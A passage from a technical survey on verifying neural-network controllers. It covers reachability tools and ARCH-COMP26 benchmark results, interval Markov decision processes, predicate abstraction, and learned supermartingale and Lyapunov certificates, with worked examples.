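u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x),

which always equals −0.5·x, so the true distance halves in every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, intervals put u in [−0.5, 0.5] and the new x in [−1.5, 1.5]. Linear bounds put u within 0.25 of −0.5·x. The new x is then within 0.25 of 0.5·x, so it lies in [−0.75, 0.75]. This is the largest possible distance after ten steps:

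| Method | Bound on the distance |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.001 |
| Linear bounds | 0.056 |
| Intervals | 57.7 |

With intervals, a controller that steadily approaches its target appears to run away from it.

Tool designers therefore try to keep the state as a variable in the physics as well. A common way to do this is with a Taylor model, a polynomial plus an interval for the error. For example, if a quantity shrinks at a rate equal to its own size, its value after 0.1 seconds is 0.905 times the starting value x₀, with an error of at most 0.00017 times x₀. The linear bounds for the network and the polynomial for the physics then refer to the same variables, so terms can cancel.

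### The 2026 competition for closed loops

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 benchmarks. The competition has no ranking, and participants may adjust their settings for each benchmark.

- **CROWN-Reach** extends α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP. It inserts linear bounds for the network into Taylor models of the physics.
- **JuliaReach** also uses Taylor models, with zonotopes for the network.
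- **CORA** uses polynomial zonotopes, in which the shared variables may be multiplied together, so that the sets can be curved.
- **immrax** combines CROWN's linear bounds with intervals or polytopes. It assumes that the network adjusts its command continuously, without sample and hold.

The table shows how many seconds three of the tools took for each proof. A dash means that the tool reported neither a proof nor a violation, and "smaller set" means that it proved the property only for fewer initial states.

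| Benchmark | State variables | Decisions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Cart with a rotating weight, ReLU network | 4 | 20 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 |
| Simple car ("unicycle") | 4 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" network | 4 | 20 | – | 67.3 | 824.7 |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
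| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | smaller set |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 30 | 411.6 | 134.9 | – |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | – | – | smaller set |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 500 | smaller set | – | – |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | violation | violation | violation |

The number of state variables explains little about which properties the tools could prove. Two tools proved that a quadrotor with 12 variables reaches the right altitude and stays there, but no tool fully proved the docking property, even though the spacecraft model has only four variables and simple physics. The docking property is a speed limit that rises with distance from the other spacecraft, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to this limit being curved. CORA's results suggest another cause, because the sets of states it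 computed grew uncontrollably while the simulated runs looked stable. JuliaReach proved the property for a range of initial speeds half as wide as the original.

Balancing a pole on a cart is hard to verify because the network makes a decision every 0.02 seconds, or 500 decisions in ten seconds. CORA proved the property only after shrinking the range of each of the four variables to 40% of its original size, leaving 2.6% of the original volume.

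Splitting the initial set reduces the error but requires more computation. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach split the set into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour. For the cart with the rotating weight, JuliaReach analysed 240 boxes.

The two navigation networks have the same architecture, and both must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. One was trained on sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified this network about 180 times faster than the other, and JuliaReach could verify only this one. Training for tight bounds therefore helps verification in a closed loop too.

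All three tools in the table refuted the airplane property. They used simulation to search for a run that violated it, then enclosed that run in small sets to account for the simulation's rounding errors. JuliaReach found that the airplane leaves the allowed region within seven decisions when every uncertain quantity starts at its highest value.

One benchmark closes the loop for a relative of the ACAS Xu networks. VerticalCAS advises a pilot every second on how fast to climb or descend, using nine small ReLU networks, one for each previous advisory. The intruder must never be within 100 feet vertically during the first ten steps. The pilot can follow most advisories with several different accelerations, and the tools did not efficiently cover all combinations. They instead fixed a rule for the pilot and tested four initial climb rates:

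| Initial climb rate (feet per second) | Pilot always picks the middle acceleration | Pilot always picks the one that leads closer to the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | safe | safe |
| −22.5 | safe | violation |
| −25.5 | violation | violation |
| −28.5 | violation | violation |

Even "safe" in the last column doesn't cover everything a pilot might do. An acceleration that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder now may cause the network to give a different advisory, so the most dangerous sequence of accelerations may not be the one that makes the worst choice at every step.

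For the single pendulum, the other tools proved that the controller meets its requirement, while immrax found a violation. These results don't contradict each other, because immrax analysed a different model of the loop, in which the controller acts continuously. For the attitude benchmark, Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result as a violation in a table but describe it as a proof in the text.

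The controllers in the competition had at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, far fewer than the largest networks that tools can verify in isolation. The tools solved, and failed to solve, essentially the same instances as in 2025. The main change was that JuliaReach became faster, for example taking 14 minutes instead of 40 on the double pendulum.

### From regions to probabilities

Reachable sets include every state the system can reach, however unlikely. To bound a probability, one can group the states into finitely many regions and solve a Markov decision process over the regions.

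Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove bounds on systems in which a network chooses actions at random. Softmax turns the network's scores into probabilities, and the system draws an action according to them. Choosing actions this way can help an agent explore or cope with incomplete information. The environment in their model is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy.

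States in the same region can have different action probabilities. A transition between regions therefore gets an interval of probabilities instead of a single number, and the result is an interval Markov decision process. The construction works as follows:

1. Take a region described by linear inequalities. The first one contains the initial states.
2. Find the lowest and highest score of each action over the region with mixed-integer programming. This is a single-decision problem, and it takes two programs per action.
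3. Turn the scores into probability intervals.
4. If an interval is wider than a chosen limit, cut the region in two and repeat steps 2 and 3 for each part.
5. For each part and each action, compute a new region that contains every possible next state.
6. Continue from the new regions for the chosen number of steps.
7. Compute the highest probability of failure that the intervals allow.

In step 3, an action's probability is highest when its own score is as high as possible and the other scores are as low as possible. Suppose "brake" scores between 1 and 2 in some region and "coast" between 0 and 0.5. The probability of braking is then at most 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, and at least 1/(1 + e⁻⁰·⁵), or 0.62. (The printed formula subtracts the lowest scores from 1 before applying softmax. That would not always give a valid bound, so it is probably a slip.)

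To decide where to cut a region, the tool runs the network on 1,000 random states in it. It picks the cut that best separates states where some action has a high probability from states where that action has a low probability. These samples affect only the number of regions. The bounds come from step 2, so an unlucky sample can't make the proof wrong.

In an example of step 7, the vehicle with two free cells in front of a wall now has perfect brakes, and its network brakes with probability 0.7 to 0.9 in every state. The vehicle crashes only if the network coasts three times in a row, so the crash probability is at most 0.3³ = 0.027. If further cuts narrow the interval to between 0.78 and 0.82, the bound falls to 0.22³, about 0.011. For a network that brakes with probability 0.8 everywhere, the true crash probability is 0.008. When an action can lead to several regions, the calculation assigns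 the most dangerous ones as much probability as their intervals allow.

The answer is an upper bound because the calculation may also assume that the system is in the worst part of its region at every step, even if that happens in no real run.

Bacci and Parker tested this on three systems, using networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. The regions were boxes, octagons (which can also have diagonal edges) or more general shapes with edges in directions chosen to suit the network. The table omits the general shapes. For cruise control, they gave higher bounds than octagons whenever the other settings were the same. "Merging" means treating a new region as part of an earlier one that contains it.

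| System | Steps | Regions | Merging | Bound on failure probability | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, few initial speeds | 20 | boxes | yes | 0 | 1 |
| Bouncing ball, more initial speeds | 20 | boxes | yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Bouncing ball, more initial speeds | 20 | boxes | no | 0.006 | 91 |
| Bouncing ball, more initial speeds | 20 | octagons | yes | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control | 7 | boxes | yes | 0.084 | 85 |
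| Cruise control | 7 | octagons | yes | 0.078 | 60 |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagons | no | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | boxes | yes | 0.057 | 71 |

In the bouncing-ball example, an agent hits the ball with a paddle to keep it bouncing, and failure means the ball stops. With more initial speeds, the bound on the probability of failure for the same network ranges from 0.63 to 0 depending on the regions, so a high bound isn't evidence that the policy is dangerous. In the cruise-control example, failure means passing through the car in front. A proven bound of 3.1% over seven decisions is too weak for a real car, and the table doesn't show how much of it is real risk.

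Most of the horizons are the longest for which the computation finished within three hours. Building the regions took most of the time, and solving the finished model took little.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) describes MOSAIC, an earlier tool by the same two researchers that also builds a finite model for a fixed number of steps. MOSAIC covers deterministic policies whose actions can fail. Its transitions need no intervals, because the failure probabilities are known numbers. The 2024 paper instead constructs the Markov chain induced by one specific policy. This avoids the error from regions, but the chain must be small enough to build.

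### Grouping states by predicates

Regions can be much larger when the only question is whether failure is possible. Predicate abstraction describes each state by a few yes-or-no statements, called predicates, and treats all states with the same answers as one abstract state. Mazouni and colleagues report that Vinzent and colleagues adapted it to neural-network policies in 2022.

Suppose a vehicle moves two cells when it coasts. When it brakes, it moves one cell and then stops, so it crashes if it has no free cell left. Its network scores "coast" with the number of free cells, d, and "brake" with 3.5. The vehicle starts with at least one free cell, and there is no upper limit on d. With the predicates "moving", "d is at least 1" and "crashed", the verifier asks the following about the moving vehicle:

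- Is there a state with d ≥ 1 in which the network coasts and the next d is 0 or less? There is none, because the network coasts only if d is at least 4, and the next d is then at least 2.
- Is there a state with d ≥ 1 in which the network brakes and the vehicle crashes? There is none either, because one free cell is enough.

The vehicle therefore stays safe forever, whatever its initial distance. Each question involves one network decision and one environment step, so an SMT solver can answer it.

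An analysis that ignored the network would raise a false alarm, because it would have to allow coasting at d = 2, which leads to d = 0 and then to a crash. An analysis without the predicate "d is at least 1" would also raise a false alarm, because it would group the harmless states with the state where d = 0.

Vinzent and colleagues tested their method on planning problems with added unsafe conditions and actions that can have several outcomes. It outperformed ordinary predicate abstraction, which ignores the policy, and worked on more problems than listing all states or searching a limited number of steps did. Mazouni and colleagues point out that someone has to supply the predicates, which takes considerable effort. The method also requires a formal model and the network's weights, and most of its optimisations work only for ReLU networks.

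### Certificates

A certificate is a function V that assigns a number to every state and thereby proves something about all runs at once. To bound the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, V must meet three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- In every other state, the expected value of V after the next step is no higher than V now.

The probability that a run from state s ever reaches an unsafe state is then at most V(s).

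To see why, suppose every run stops as soon as it becomes unsafe. The average of V over all runs can't rise, so after any number of steps it is at most V(s). V is at least 1 on each run that has become unsafe and at least 0 on the others, so the share of unsafe runs is at most V(s), however long the runs continue. Along these runs, V is a supermartingale, which is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value.

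For the vehicle whose brakes fail with probability 0.2 and whose policy always brakes, let V be 0 once it has stopped, 1 after a crash, and 0.2^(d+1) with d free cells left. The expected value of V after braking is 0.2 times V(d−1), which equals V(d). With two free cells, the bound is 0.008, which is the true crash probability. The same formula covers a road of any length, whereas a solver would need one equation per cell.

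V need not be exact. For example, 0.3^(d+1) also meets the conditions and gives a valid but looser bound of 0.027.

A network can serve as V. If d = −1 represents a crash, this small ReLU network returns the exact values 1, 0.2, 0.04 and 0.008 for d from −1 to 2:

V(d) = 0.008 + 0.032·ReLU(2 − d) + 0.128·ReLU(1 − d) + 0.64·ReLU(−d)

The best straight line that meets the conditions on these points gives a bound of 0.077 at d = 2, almost ten times the true value.

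Other certificates prove other properties. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, compares a Lyapunov function to stored energy that runs down until the system settles at its resting state, where the energy is lowest. VNN-COMP's drone benchmark is based on this kind of certificate. A ranking function proves that a program ends, because its value falls at every step and cannot fall forever. Further rules are used to prove that a system reaches a goal while avoiding danger, or that it keeps returning to a set of states.

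The accumulation of small risks also limits certificates. A vehicle that drives forever with a constant risk per hour will have an accident with probability 1, so V must be at least 1 and the bound is useless. The three conditions therefore help only if the task ends or the risk per hour falls toward zero.

### Learning a certificate and checking it

For continuous states, few people could write down a good V by hand. Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks*, train one in a loop:

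1. Draw random states and train the network V on them. The loss penalises values below 1 in unsafe states, expected increases elsewhere, and high values in the initial states.
2. Ask the SMT solver Z3 whether any state at all breaks one of the conditions.
3. If Z3 finds such a state, add it to the training set and return to step 1. If none exists, V is a certificate, and its highest value over the initial states is the proven bound.

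Only step 2 has to be rigorous. Training can use estimates of the expected next value from simulated steps and replace ReLU with a smooth function, because the solver checks the final ReLU network without relying on these approximations.

In this loop, the single-decision verifier checks the certificate instead of a controller. For the braking vehicle, the third condition is 0.2·V(d−1) ≤ V(d), which contains two copies of the same network with different inputs. If the randomness follows a continuous distribution, such as the normal, the expected value is an integral, and the tool needs a symbolic expression for it.

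Abate and colleagues tried the method on 17 small programs. Some describe moving robots, and others describe loops running on unreliable hardware. They compared it with linear certificates, which a linear program can find in under half a second. Training and checking a neural certificate took between six seconds and four minutes, and the networks had only one to four neurons.

- For four programs no linear certificate existed, and the neural ones gave bounds between 0.04 and 0.12.
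- For a robot moving along a road beside a cliff, with two state variables, the bound on falling off improved from 0.455 to below 0.06.
- For seven simple programs, the linear certificates were slightly tighter.

In another example, a robot starts at x = 10 and in each step moves 2 to the left or 1 to the right with equal probability. It is safe once x is negative and fails if x exceeds 100. The linear certificate bounds the probability of failure by 0.099 and the neural one by 0.027. A certificate written by hand shows that both bounds are far too high. Let g be the golden ratio, about 1.618, and let V(x) = g^(x−101). The average of g⁻² and g is exactly 1, so the expected value of V stays constant as the robot moves, and V is at least 1 wherever x exceeds 100. At x = 10 this gives a bound of about 10⁻¹⁹. A network with three ReLUs is made of a few straight pieces and can't follow a curve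 that rises by 19 orders of magnitude. A bound that improves on an earlier method's may therefore still overstate the risk by many orders of magnitude.

### Certificates for neural controllers

None of these 17 programs contains a neural controller. With one, the third condition becomes

expected value of V(next state under the controller's action) ≤ V(state),

and the verifier has to bound a chain of the controller, the physics and V. Abate and colleagues refer to work by Lechner, Žikelić, Chatterjee and Henzinger from 2022 that learns supermartingales to prove stability for systems with random disturbances. Such a proof establishes that the system settles down with probability 1, rather than a limit on the probability of an accident.

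When a formula is too complicated for an SMT solver, a verifier can check the condition on a grid, as in the Lipschitz proof for the small network. Let D(s) be the expected change in V in one step from state s. If D has Lipschitz constant K and every state is within δ of a grid point, then showing that D is at most −K·δ at each grid point proves that V does not rise in expectation from any state.

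Without random disturbances, D involves only one next state, so verifiers for single decisions can bound it by splitting. Several VNN-COMP benchmarks consist of such questions. They include the benchmarks on the stability of a drone with six state variables and on safety certificates for controllers, which α,β-CROWN solved completely in 2026.

The drone benchmark leaves out a small neighbourhood of the resting state, which is why its region is shaped like a ring. V can't fall any further at the resting state, and very close to it V falls by too little for the proof to confirm the decrease, given the slack in the bounds. Leaving out the neighbourhood avoids this problem, but the proof then shows only that the drone gets close to the resting state. A separate argument has to cover what happens inside the excluded neighbourhood.

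The competition's new specification format, VNN-LIB 2.0, should make such benchmarks easier to write. Ladner and colleagues explain that the old format could not express properties that involve several networks or apply one network more than once. Users therefore had to encode a condition that compares V before and after a step as a single combined network. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets them declare the controller and the certificate separately.

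### What each method requires

The methods differ in what someone has to supply besides the network's weights, and in how long a period the proof covers.

| Method | Also requires | Period covered | Result | State variables in the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable sets | equations of motion | fixed time | safe or not, ignoring probabilities | up to 12 |
| Interval Markov decision processes | equations of motion, finite list of actions | 6 to 20 decisions | upper bound on failure probability | 2 to 4 |
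| Predicate abstraction | formal model, predicates | unlimited | safe or not, ignoring probabilities | planning problems |
| Supermartingales | exact probabilities of each step | unlimited | upper bound on failure probability | 1 or 2 for the robots described |
| Lyapunov functions | equations of motion | unlimited | stable or not | 6 |

Abate argues that certificates could ease the state-space explosion because they avoid building a finite model, which takes a long time or a lot of memory. The main task is then to find the certificate function. For the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, a certificate always exists, since the true probability meets all three conditions. But that function may be too complicated for a small network to represent or for the solver to check. If the search fails, the user doesn't learn whether the system is unsafe or the network V was too small. Reachability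 tools, by contrast, can return a run that breaks the requirement.

The quadrotor proof in the first row handles 12 variables, but it follows one set of initial states for five seconds, and its sets form a tube that fills only a tiny part of the 12-dimensional space. In the attitude benchmark, each of the six variables starts within a range of 0.01. These results therefore don't show that reachable sets are the best method for large systems in general. A Lyapunov function, by contrast, has to satisfy its condition everywhere in a region, including states that no run from a given starting point would visit. A grid with ten values per variable has a million cells for six variables and a trillion for twelve.
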